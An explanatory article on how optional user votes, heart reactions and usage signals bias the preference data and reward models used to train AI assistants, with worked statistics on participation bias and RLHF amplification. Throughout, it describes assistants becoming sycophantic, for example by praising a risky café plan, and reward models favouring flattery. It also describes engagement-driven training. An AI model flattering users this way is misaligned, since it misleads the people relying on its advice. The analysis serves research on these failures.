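# How user votes and usage signals skew the ratings that train AI assistants

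## How votes and usage data enter the training of assistants

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI answers written requests with text from a large language model, a neural network that learned to produce language from a vast number of documents. Companies keep adjusting the model long after they release it, partly using feedback from users. Some of this feedback comes from votes, which are ratings that users choose to give by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, adding an emoji to an answer, or picking one of two answers shown side by side. Developers also log usage signals, which are actions other than rating, such as continuing a chat, asking for a new answer, or coming back the next day. Engagement is a developer's measure of how often and how much people use the product.

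Votes and usage data are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from people who rely on the assistant. But voting is optional, and those who vote may want different things from the users who stay silent. Training on such data may therefore make assistants warmer, more flattering or harder to stop using than most users would choose. The best-known form of this problem is sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with or flatters a user when the situation calls for correction or candour.

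Suppose a user wants to put their savings into a café and pastes the plan into an assistant, which gives two answers. Answer A praises the vision and offers to draft a menu. Answer B points out that the savings cover four months of rent, while the plan projects no profit for a year. The user clicks on A. The developer now has the request, both answers and the choice, but can't tell from them whether the user thought A more useful, enjoyed it more, or never read as far as B.

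### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a pre-trained model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a jumble of facts about governors, legislation and the calendar. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example requests paired with good responses so that it learns to answer.

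The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer can score some requests by checking a sum against the right answer or running a program's tests. For requests without such a check, such as advice about a café, developers rely on human preferences. Lambert describes this part of training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Votes therefore have a good deal of influence on an assistant's tone, where flattery would show up, and little on its arithmetic.

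### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response, and use its scores instead of human ratings. They train the reward model on preference data, which are records of which response a person preferred.

The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

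$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the comparisons.

Suppose 100 people compare the two café answers and 70 choose the flattering one, A. If the reward model scores both answers equally, it predicts an even split and the average loss is 0.693. A gap of 0.85 in favour of A lowers the loss to 0.611. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.727, because the model then gives too low a probability to B, which 30 people chose. The best gap is $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$, where the formula gives A a 70% chance of being chosen.

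A real reward model is a neural network that takes the text as input, so what it learns from this pair carries over to other pairs. If chosen answers tend to contain praise, praise will also raise the score of a reply about someone's novel or divorce. The 70% is a share of the people who chose, and the formula leaves out those who saw both answers and clicked on neither.

A thumbs-up or a heart comes without a rejected alternative, so developers train a classifier to estimate from a conversation the probability that the latest response will receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the "love" reaction, labelling a response 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not. A response that somebody read and used but didn't react to therefore gets the same label as a bad one.

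### User signals and paid judgement

Preference data has traditionally come from paid annotators, who do far more than a user who clicks to vote. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of responses independently. The annotators followed written guidelines, rated their preference on a six-point scale and justified it in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts, and they could reject both responses as invalid. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

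Guidelines of this kind appear to shift attention towards substance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examined the reasons annotators wrote for an earlier dataset in the same series, and found stylistic considerations in 5.9% and sycophantic ones, such as similarity to the user's own view, in 1.4%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because annotators told to judge substance will also write about substance, whatever actually influenced them. Paid judgement is a useful but imperfect baseline for comparison. Lambert lists sycophancy and a preference for long answers among the biases that enter annotators' data too.

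User signals depart from that baseline in different ways:

| Signal | What the user does | How it differs from a paid annotator's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Presses a button under one answer | No alternative to compare, no shared standard for what earns a thumb |
| Emoji reaction | Attaches a heart or similar symbol | May convey thanks or affection as easily as a view of quality |
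| Side-by-side choice | Picks one of two answers | Closest to the annotator's task, but with one untrained rater, no reasons and no check on care |
| Continuation | Sends another message | Not a judgement; a fascinated user and one who has to correct a mistake both continue |
| Regeneration | Requests a fresh answer | Hints at dissatisfaction without locating the fault; may be curiosity |
| Follow-up message | Corrects, complains or thanks in the next turn | Can name the fault in words, but by that user's own standard |
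| Return visit | Opens the product again a day or a week later | Reflects the whole experience and much else in the user's life, not one answer |

Of these signals, follow-up messages carry the most information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and repeats the instruction, a complaint that no button could have conveyed. Return visits carry the least information, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from the text of a response.

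Users have one advantage over annotators, which is that they know what they were asking for. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts on responses to their own queries, but note that their ratings lack any quality control. A company can give its annotators a test question with a known answer, or show them the same pair twice to check their consistency, but it cannot do either to someone who came for help with a budget. Cai and Li therefore model each user as attentive some of the time and choosing at random the rest. If 70% of careful raters would prefer answer A, a user who is attentive half the time picks it 60% of the time. This kind of carelessness moves results towards an even split without reversing the preference. Self-selection is a more serious problem because it can change which answer wins.

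The user's stake in the question also has a drawback. The café's would-be owner has savings at risk and receives a compliment in answer A, and neither is true of a hired rater who compares the two answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with a question that remains open in the field, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses, given the danger of sycophancy. Products that have users vote on their own conversations have already adopted the riskier arrangement, in which the same person does both.

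### Where the signals act

User data can act as a reward during training. A reward model trained on votes scores each new answer, usually alongside other scores for things like accuracy and safety, and the developer decides how much weight each score gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a mix, to which the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The weights matter because adding a signal reduces the influence of the existing ones.

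Developers can instead use the same data to choose which examples the model trains on. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure, called rejection sampling, for Meta's social chat characters. The developers take a prompt from user traffic, generate several candidate responses, score them all, and keep the best one for supervised fine-tuning if its score clears a threshold. Of the user signals they tried, they settled on two for this selection: the predicted chance that the user would continue within ten minutes and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

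Usage affects the training data before anyone scores a response, because people who chat more contribute more conversations. Nie and colleagues limited each character to 3% of their sample, however popular it was.

Finally, user data can decide whether a finished model reaches the public. In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI says it consults thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, among other measures. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week. They compared the versions on breadth (the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all) and depth (the average amount of use among those who did). Han and colleagues suggest an earlier check, in which the developer holds back a model if their classifier predicts fewer hearts for it.

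Random assignment makes the two groups of users in a release test comparable with each other, but it doesn't remove self-selection, because the votes within each group still come only from people who choose to vote. Usage measures avoid this gap because they can cover everyone in the test, but they contain no judgement of quality. A release test also shapes an assistant's behaviour even when no vote enters training. A company that always ships the candidate with the higher thumbs-up rate is selecting for thumbs-up with each release. Lambert notes that some applications train on users' choices while others only use them to evaluate models, but this difference matters less than it might seem for how a product changes over the long run.

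### Who votes, what draws a vote, and what it means

Suppose 80% of the votes on an assistant's business advice are thumbs-up. The advice may be good, but the figure may also depend on who votes, which responses draw votes, and what a vote expresses. Enthusiastic founders might vote daily while sceptical accountants never do. The same people might vote when an answer delights them and close the window when it disappoints them. Han and colleagues describe a case of this, in which users tend not to react positively to a refusal even when refusing is right. Or everyone might vote on everything, but use a thumbs-up to mean "thanks, that was kind" as often as "this is correct".

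Discussions of biased feedback often confuse unrepresentative votes with ratings that measure pleasure instead of quality, although the two problems need different remedies. If a company could make every user vote on every response, differences in who votes and which responses draw votes would disappear. The would-be café owner would still choose answer A, though, because better sampling doesn't change a rating based on pleasure. Conversely, a sincere judgement of quality misleads if it comes from an unusual minority.

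Users sometimes explain their feedback in follow-up messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted corrections and complaints from real conversations and had a language model decide which contained a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. The model accepted 47.9%, and a human reviewer who checked 165 of the decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. Much of the rejected feedback was personal, such as when a user requests a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't mean every pasta recipe should be vegan. The researchers could sort the feedback because they had the messages, whereas a thumbs-down alone would have looked like a judgment of the recipe itself.

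### Engagement as a goal and engagement by accident

Some developers pursue engagement openly. Nie and colleagues aim to raise the breadth and depth of engagement with social chat characters, and they validate each new model against those measures. By that standard, training succeeds when the characters become more absorbing. Anyone who objects to that result has to dispute the goal, because more representative votes would only help the developer reach it.

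In the other case, a developer wants good answers and uses ratings as a stand-in for quality, but ends up with a more agreeable assistant because agreeable answers rate well. Better measurement could bring the assistant closer to what the developer wants. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) places the company in this group. It denies trying to hold users' attention and describes less time in the product as often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that they come back to what is useful. They often do, but they also come back for reassurance, and OpenAI can't distinguish the two reasons by counting visits.

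The distinction between measuring quality and measuring engagement is not always sharp. Han and colleagues present the heart reaction as a practical proxy for satisfaction, which makes it sound like a measure of quality. But they chose it over the thumbs-up partly because it correlated more strongly with engagement, measured by whether users were still active in their second week. They also caution that their classifier, used alone, would give too much weight to a narrow dimension that mainly captures positive tone.

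## How unequal voting shifts ratings and how training enlarges the shift

Suppose the developer of an assistant wants to know how many of its users would prefer the flattering café answer, A, to the candid one, B. The developer shows the pair once to every user and counts the votes. The count would answer the question if everyone voted, but some users vote far more readily than others. A user's voting rate is the share of the responses shown to them on which they vote. Participation bias is the error that arises when users with high voting rates have different preferences from the rest.

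### Participation bias

Let $v_i$ be the chance that user $i$ votes on this pair, and let $p_i$ be 1 if that user prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. Each user adds $v_i$ to the expected number of votes and $v_i p_i$ to the expected number of votes for A. With many users, A's share of the votes is therefore close to $E[vp]/E[v]$, where $E$ stands for the average over all users, voters or not. The covariance of voting rate and preference, $\mathrm{Cov}(v,p) = E[vp] - E[v]E[p]$, is positive when frequent voters lean towards A. Substituting it for $E[vp]$ gives

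$$\text{observed preference} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,p)}{E[v]}.$$

The votes show the true average plus the covariance of voting rate and preference, divided by the mean voting rate.

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 90,000 vote 1% of the time, and 40% of them prefer A. The other 10,000 vote 10% of the time, and 70% of them prefer A.

| Group | Users | Users who prefer A | Votes cast | Votes for A |
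|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional voters | 90,000 | 36,000 | 900 | 360 |
| Frequent voters | 10,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 43,000 (43%) | 1,900 | 1,060 (55.8%) |

A tenth of the users cast more than half of the votes, which reverses the majority. Dividing the covariance (0.00243) by the mean voting rate (0.019), as in the formula, gives a shift of 12.8 percentage points, which matches the table.

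The example assumes that votes are sincere, that every user sees the pair exactly once, and that voters in each group have the same preferences as non-voters. The skew disappears if the two groups vote equally often or have the same preferences. It reverses if the frequent voters are the ones who like candour. If only 10% of them preferred A, A's true share would be 37%, but its share of the votes would be 24%.

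With these preferences, the frequent voters need to vote only 4.5 times as often as the others for the wrong answer to win. However often they vote, the observed share for A can't pass 70%, their own level of support for it.

Survey statisticians have long known this result. In *Working with Response Probabilities*, Bethlehem (2020) gives an equivalent formula for web surveys that anyone may fill in, and concludes from it that the bias grows as the average response rate falls. That holds only if the covariance stays the same. If every café user voted twice as often, the covariance and the average voting rate would both double, and the votes would still show 55.8%. A low voting rate does make larger errors possible, though. Bethlehem calculates that the largest possible error for a survey with a 60% response rate is 0.8 standard deviations of the quantity measured. For a Dutch web survey completed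 by about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults, it is 8.6 standard deviations. A bound that loose excludes nothing for a yes-or-no preference, because a share can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

### Why more votes do not remove the error

The obvious response to a doubtful count is to collect more votes. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out why this fails for samples that select themselves. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's chance of responding with the plain fact of whether they did. Let $f$ be the fraction of users who voted, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of preference across all users, and $\rho$ the correlation between having voted and preferring A. Then

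$$\text{observed} - \text{true} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Meng labels the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is exact and holds regardless of why people respond, as long as the recorded answers are honest.

In the café example, $f$ is 0.019, so the middle factor is 7.19, and $\sigma$ is 0.495. A correlation of only 0.036, which most researchers would consider negligible, is then enough to produce an error of 12.8 points.

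The number of votes appears in the identity only as a fraction of the population. If the developer had 100 million users of the same kind, it would collect 1.9 million votes, and 55.8% of them would again favour A. The margin of error from a standard formula would shrink from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.07. The true figure of 43% lies outside both margins, so the developer would be far more certain of the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

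Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would give an answer as accurate as such a sample does, which is roughly $f/((1-f)\rho^2)$. This comes to about 15 people for both the café votes and the 1.9 million votes. From survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump at about −0.005. He calculates that with a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of 400.

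Collecting more votes makes the result more accurate only if the new votes come from underrepresented groups. A sample of 99% of a population has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased, but *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) rejects the conclusion that each step towards 99% must therefore help. Suppose a reminder raises the occasional voters' rate from 1% to 5% and leaves the frequent voters' rate at 10%. The votes then show 45.5% for A, which is close to the true share and on the correct side of 50%. A reminder that raised both groups' rates by the same factor would not have changed A's share of the votes.

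The developer can't estimate $\rho$ from the votes either, because everyone in the data has voted. That would require information about people who didn't vote, and the same requirement limits any attempt to correct the count by weighting.

### When the verdict decides whether there is a vote

Whether someone votes can depend on the occasion as well as on their habits. For example, someone who otherwise never votes may press thumbs-down on a very bad answer. Statisticians call ratings "missing not at random" when whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been. This can distort a count even if all users are alike.

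Take 10,000 responses, 80% of which satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones vote, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and the approval rate reads 44%. In general, with a true satisfaction rate $q$ and voting rates $v_+$ and $v_-$ for satisfied and dissatisfied users,

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{v_+}{v_-}.$$

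Here unequal voting divides the true odds of 4 to 1 by five, giving 0.8 to 1. The covariance formula gives the same result when applied to responses instead of users. Satisfaction and voting have a covariance of −0.0064, and dividing this by the mean voting rate of 0.018 puts measured approval 35.6 percentage points below the true 80%. The error disappears when satisfied and dissatisfied users vote equally often. If the rates were reversed, with satisfied users voting at 5% and dissatisfied users at 1%, measured approval would be 95%.

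Errors of this size may occur in real products. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose feedback averaged 34% positive, while the corrected estimate of its quality was 83%. Under the formula, dissatisfied users would have to vote about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap alone. Because the 83% comes from a statistical correction, the gap is an estimate of the error rather than a direct measurement. In the paper's simulations, which treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, the plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 points.

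An excess of complaints is weak evidence that most users are dissatisfied unless we know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that dissatisfied responses outnumber satisfied ones by more than two to one in WildFeedback, a dataset of real conversations. A ratio of exactly two to one could come from an assistant that satisfies a third of its users, if all users are equally likely to react, or from one that satisfies 80%, if dissatisfied users are eight times as likely to react as satisfied ones.

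An approval rate that is too low doesn't necessarily harm training, because reward models use only differences between scores. If the ratio $v_+/v_-$ is the same for every kind of response, the odds of approval all shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the ratio depends on style. Suppose candid answers satisfy 85% of users, who vote at the rates above, while warm answers satisfy only 80%, but 3% of those satisfied users press thumbs-up. For every 10,000 responses of each kind, the candid style collects 85 thumbs-up and 75 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 53%. The warm style collects 240 and 100, or 71%, so it rates much higher despite satisfying fewer people. A signal like Meta's heart reaction counts silence as zero, so dissatisfied users add nothing to the total and the warm style leads by 2.4% to 0.85%. The effect would reverse if people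 gave a thumbs-up more readily for a warning than for a compliment.

### Usage signals and the choice of whose average to take

Usage signals cover every user but still count users unequally, because someone who has ten conversations a week supplies ten times as many records as someone who has one.

The same algebra applies when the number of conversations, $u$, replaces the voting rate, so the average per conversation equals the average per user plus $\mathrm{Cov}(u,p)/E[u]$. If the 10% of users who lean towards A have ten times as many conversations as the others, 55.8% of conversations will involve a person who prefers A, although only 43% of people do. A user's expected number of votes is their number of conversations multiplied by their voting rate. If the same 10% are also ten times as likely to vote in each conversation, and the developer shows a pair every time, A's share of the votes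 rises to 67.5%.

Whether usage weighting is an error depends on what the developer wanted to measure. Meng argues that data quality always depends on the purpose, and that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Usage logs correctly measure the average conversation but are a biased measure of the average person.

There is a good case for ratings that reflect the average conversation rather than the average user. The assistant can help or fail someone in every conversation, and a person who relies on it ten times a day has more at stake than one who tried it once. Heavy users also know the product better. A developer trying to do the most good across all its assistant's answers should arguably give each answer equal weight.

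One argument for counting each user equally is that a change in tone affects everyone. Many occasional users are occasional because the current tone doesn't suit them, so weighting by use gives the least say to the people the product serves worst. Use also depends partly on how the assistant behaves. If flattery makes some people who like it talk to the assistant twice as much, their ratings count double in the next usage-weighted average. A per-user average doesn't reward the developer for that extra use, at least while the same people remain users.

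Neither argument settles the matter for every product. The second seems stronger when the question is whether the assistant has become too absorbing, because heavy use is then what is in dispute. Whether the developer states its choice matters more than which option it chooses, because in the example above it is true that most conversations involve someone who prefers A but false that most users do.

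Votes are harder to defend in this way, because hardly anybody would want an assistant to please its users in proportion to how often they vote. Frequent voters might deserve more weight if they voted because they cared more. But in the café example the voting rate is a general habit, so the developer can't infer from it how much a user cares about this pair.

### How training enlarges the shift

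Standard training methods usually turn a 12.8-point error in the ratings into a much larger error in the assistant's behaviour, though in principle the two could be the same size.

Reinforcement learning raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model near a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The penalty is a constant, $\beta$, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the model that strikes the best balance gives response $y$ with probability

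$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $r$ the reward, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and a model that pursues the reward harder.

If the reference model gives A and B equally often and the reward model fits the votes exactly, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.558/0.442) = +0.233$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.33}$, or about 10, so the assistant gives A, the flattering answer, 91% of the time. If the reward model had learned the true preferences, the gap would have been $\ln(0.43/0.57) = -0.282$, and the assistant would flatter less than 6% of the time.

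The calculation amounts to raising the odds among the raters to the power $1/\beta$, here the tenth power. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A for other values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Trained on the votes (55.8% for A) | Trained on the true average (43% for A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 36.3% |
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

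Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the two-answer version of this result and report that developers typically set the penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, a preference shared by 80% of raters becomes a response the model gives 99.9999% of the time. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) helps explain why developers keep the penalty low. It found that, for two series of 7-billion-parameter models, weakening the penalty generally improved benchmark scores until it became too weak. With no penalty, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out, the model would give only the majority's answer.

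Training amplifies whichever answer the ratings favour, whether warm or candid. Accurate ratings would have led the café assistant to cut its flattery from 50% to under 6%, well below the 43% of users who like it. A skew does the most damage near an even split, where it can change which answer leads. If 60% of users preferred A but the votes showed 65%, the trained model would give A 99.8% of the time instead of 98.3%, a difference few people would notice.

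A model should probably exaggerate majorities when a question has a right answer. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants the assistant to assert it half the time. Slocum and colleagues also grant that some of the disagreement among raters is random error, which a majority rule filters out, but they see a loss in matters of taste. They propose a training method that can make the model's answers match the population's preferences in proportion, though the best results in their experiments came from a setting between that and the standard one. A model trained proportionally on the café votes would still give A 55.8% of the time, so it would pass on the participation bias without enlarging it.

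The 91% figure depends on several assumptions besides the value of $\beta$. It assumes that the reference model gives A and B equally often. If the reference model gave the flattering answer only 1% of the time, training on the votes would raise that to 9%. The figure also assumes that votes are the only part of the reward that differs between A and B. If votes make up a fifth of a mixed reward and the rest scores both answers equally, the effective gap falls to 0.047 and the assistant gives A 61% of the time. If an accuracy score favoured B by more than 0.047 after weighting, the assistant would give B more often than A. Finally, the formula assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training only approximates.

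Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise the calculation to any number of responses and any behaviour. Let $g$ measure the behaviour, for example 1 if a response endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w = e^{r/\beta}$. With averages taken over the responses of the starting model, their theorem says that

$$\text{trained rate} - \text{starting rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,g)}{E[w]}.$$

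This formula has the same form as the one for participation bias. Unequal voting reweights users by how often they vote, and training reweights responses by the exponential of their reward.

The theorem also shows when optimisation leaves a behaviour unchanged or reduces it. Optimisation changes nothing if the starting model gives only one kind of response, because there is nothing to reweight. Under light optimisation, the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing or correcting responses have the higher average reward. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting responses have the higher average. Agreement can become less common even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model averages log-odds, not percentages, so a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins.

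Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, so optimisation made the model more truthful on most prompts. The experiment confirms the link between reward and behaviour, but the reward models were trained on general preference data, so it can't show whether user votes would favour agreement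 or correction.

Keeping only the highest-scoring of several candidate responses, as Meta does in the rejection sampling for its social characters, enlarges a skew even more crudely. Suppose half of all candidates are flattering and the reward model scores every flattering one slightly higher than the candid ones. With four candidates, a flattering response is selected unless all four are candid, which happens one time in 16. About 94% of the selected responses are therefore flattering, however small the gap in scores. If the reward model scored candid responses slightly higher instead, about 6% would be flattering.

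The enlargement may begin earlier, in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses that differed in one superficial feature, such as padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, which means the models rewarded features that people mildly disliked. A reward model trained on the café votes might therefore learn a gap for praise well above the +0.233 that an exact fit would give.

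### Repeated releases

The calculations above describe one round of voting and training. Developers repeat the cycle, and each release changes which users are there to vote on the next one.

Suppose the company ships the flattering assistant and, from each release to the next, keeps 95% of the users who prefer A and 85% of those who prefer B. Nobody changes their mind and no new users join. Over three releases, the share of remaining users who prefer A rises from 43% to 45.7%, then 48.5%, then 51.3%, and A's share of the votes rises from 55.8% to 63.8%. The winner of the vote is now the assistant most users prefer, because so many of those who preferred B have left. The company has also lost 28% of its users, which it might notice unless growth covers the loss.

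New users slow the drift but don't stop it. If they arrive at a steady rate and 43% of them prefer A, the user population eventually settles at 69% in favour of A, because those who prefer A stay for 20 releases on average and the others for fewer than seven.

In that example the departure rates were fixed. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies the full loop, in which users leave according to how badly the model serves them and the developer retrains on those who remain. In one of the paper's examples, half of the users want the value −1 and half want +1, which could stand for blunt and effusive answers. The model minimises the average squared error and starts at 0, equally far from everyone. Under the paper's departure rule, this balance is unstable. Any small surplus on one side pulls the model towards it, the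 other side leaves faster, and the model ends up serving only one group. In a simulation with two groups of equal size and nearly equal accuracy, random fluctuations were enough to start the process, and after 500 rounds hardly anyone from one group remained.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) states the condition behind such results. Once a group's share starts to grow, it keeps growing if a larger share makes the model serve that group better and the other group worse, and if people stay or leave according to how well the model serves them. The proof also assumes that the groups start in the same proportion as new arrivals and that both are growing at first.

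Assistants may not meet these conditions. People whose employer supplies the assistant keep using it whether or not they like its tone. A model that adapts its tone to each user can please both groups, so growth in one group no longer harms the other. Unhappy users may also vote more than happy ones before they leave, which pushes the ratings back towards what they want. Retraining can also make the data more representative. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) found this effect over time in a simulated recommender, though it was much slower for one group than for the other. The studies are all mathematical models or simulations of simpler systems, so they show that a retention loop can happen but not whether one has occurred in any assistant.

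The A/B tests used to decide on each release also over-represent frequent users, because people enter a test only if they visit while it runs. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019; work done largely at Microsoft) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit daily and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors.

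Someone who visits with probability $p$ each day has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of appearing in a test that lasts $k$ days. Suppose the 10% of café users who lean towards A open the assistant every day, while the rest open it about once every 30 days. Suppose too that the developer learns every participant's preference and counts each person once, so that unequal voting plays no part. A one-day test would put support for A at 63%. A one-week test, the length Meta typically uses for its social characters, would put it at 50.3%, still a majority for the wrong answer. A 30-day test would put it at 44%.

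Longer tests reduce the bias, but slowly. Wang and colleagues show that doubling a test's length only halves the bias when a product has many very light users. They also offer a correction that estimates the trend by leaving out one day at a time. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction cut the average error from 0.022 to −0.002. When the effect also wore off with use, as novelty effects do, the error fell only from 0.037 to 0.013.

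How much the bias matters depends on what is being measured. Wang and colleagues focus on the effect summed over all the days on which people used the product, divided by the number of participants. People who never use the product add nothing to that sum, so leaving them out exaggerates the effect but cannot change its sign. If the metric instead averages within each user first, so that everyone counts equally, the bias can change the sign, as it does in the café figures. A short test is therefore riskier for a developer that weights people equally than for one that weights them by use.

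All of this assumes that the version under test doesn't change how often people visit. Wang and colleagues advise checking that the average number of active days is the same in both groups, and report that in their experience most experiments pass. A warmer assistant might well fail, because it could lead people to visit more often, which is what a developer wants if it treats return visits as a sign of success.

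## Who leaves feedback and on which responses

For several products, researchers have measured how much more often some people vote than others, but hardly anyone has measured whether the most frequent voters want something different from the rest.

### Self-selection in online reviews

Researchers documented self-selection bias in product reviews before AI assistants existed. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the tendency of people with very good or very bad experiences to post more often than people with moderate ones. Reviewers also often write about just the one or two aspects that struck them most.

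Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle, and 10% of those who would give it one or five stars write a review, compared with 2% of everyone else.

| Stars | Buyers | Reviews | Share of buyers | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 250 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 20% | 50% |

Most buyers think the kettle is decent, but the most common review rating is five stars, with a smaller peak at one. Reviews average 3.9 stars, only slightly above the 3.6 average for all buyers, because delighted and angry buyers are both more likely to post reviews and their effects on the average partly cancel out.

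Who reviews a product also changes over its life. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises research on why a product's ratings tend to fall. Li and Hitt (2008) found that early buyers like a product more than later ones do, and Moe and Schweidel (2012) found that whether people post a rating depends on the ratings already there. Chen and colleagues add another cause, which is that the same voters grew stricter on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. These voters' chance of rejecting both answers from an unchanged pair of models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month.

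Assistants don't show users each other's thumbs, so the effect Moe and Schweidel found shouldn't apply to them. Early enthusiasm could still affect ratings if the first people to try a new version are its keenest users. Reviews are an imperfect guide to how people use thumbs, because writing a review takes some effort and reaches an audience, whereas a thumb is a private click that someone could make fifty times a day.

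### How often people rate an assistant

Users rarely rate responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of a coding assistant that Google provides to its own engineers. They drew 372 developers at random from those who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks of spring 2025. These developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, in about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 developers could have voted, and at least two thirds never did.

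The developers gave more feedback in their messages than through thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A language model classed about 7% of the turns as negative in tone and 1% as positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that people complain because they have to correct the assistant to get a better answer, while praise is seldom necessary.

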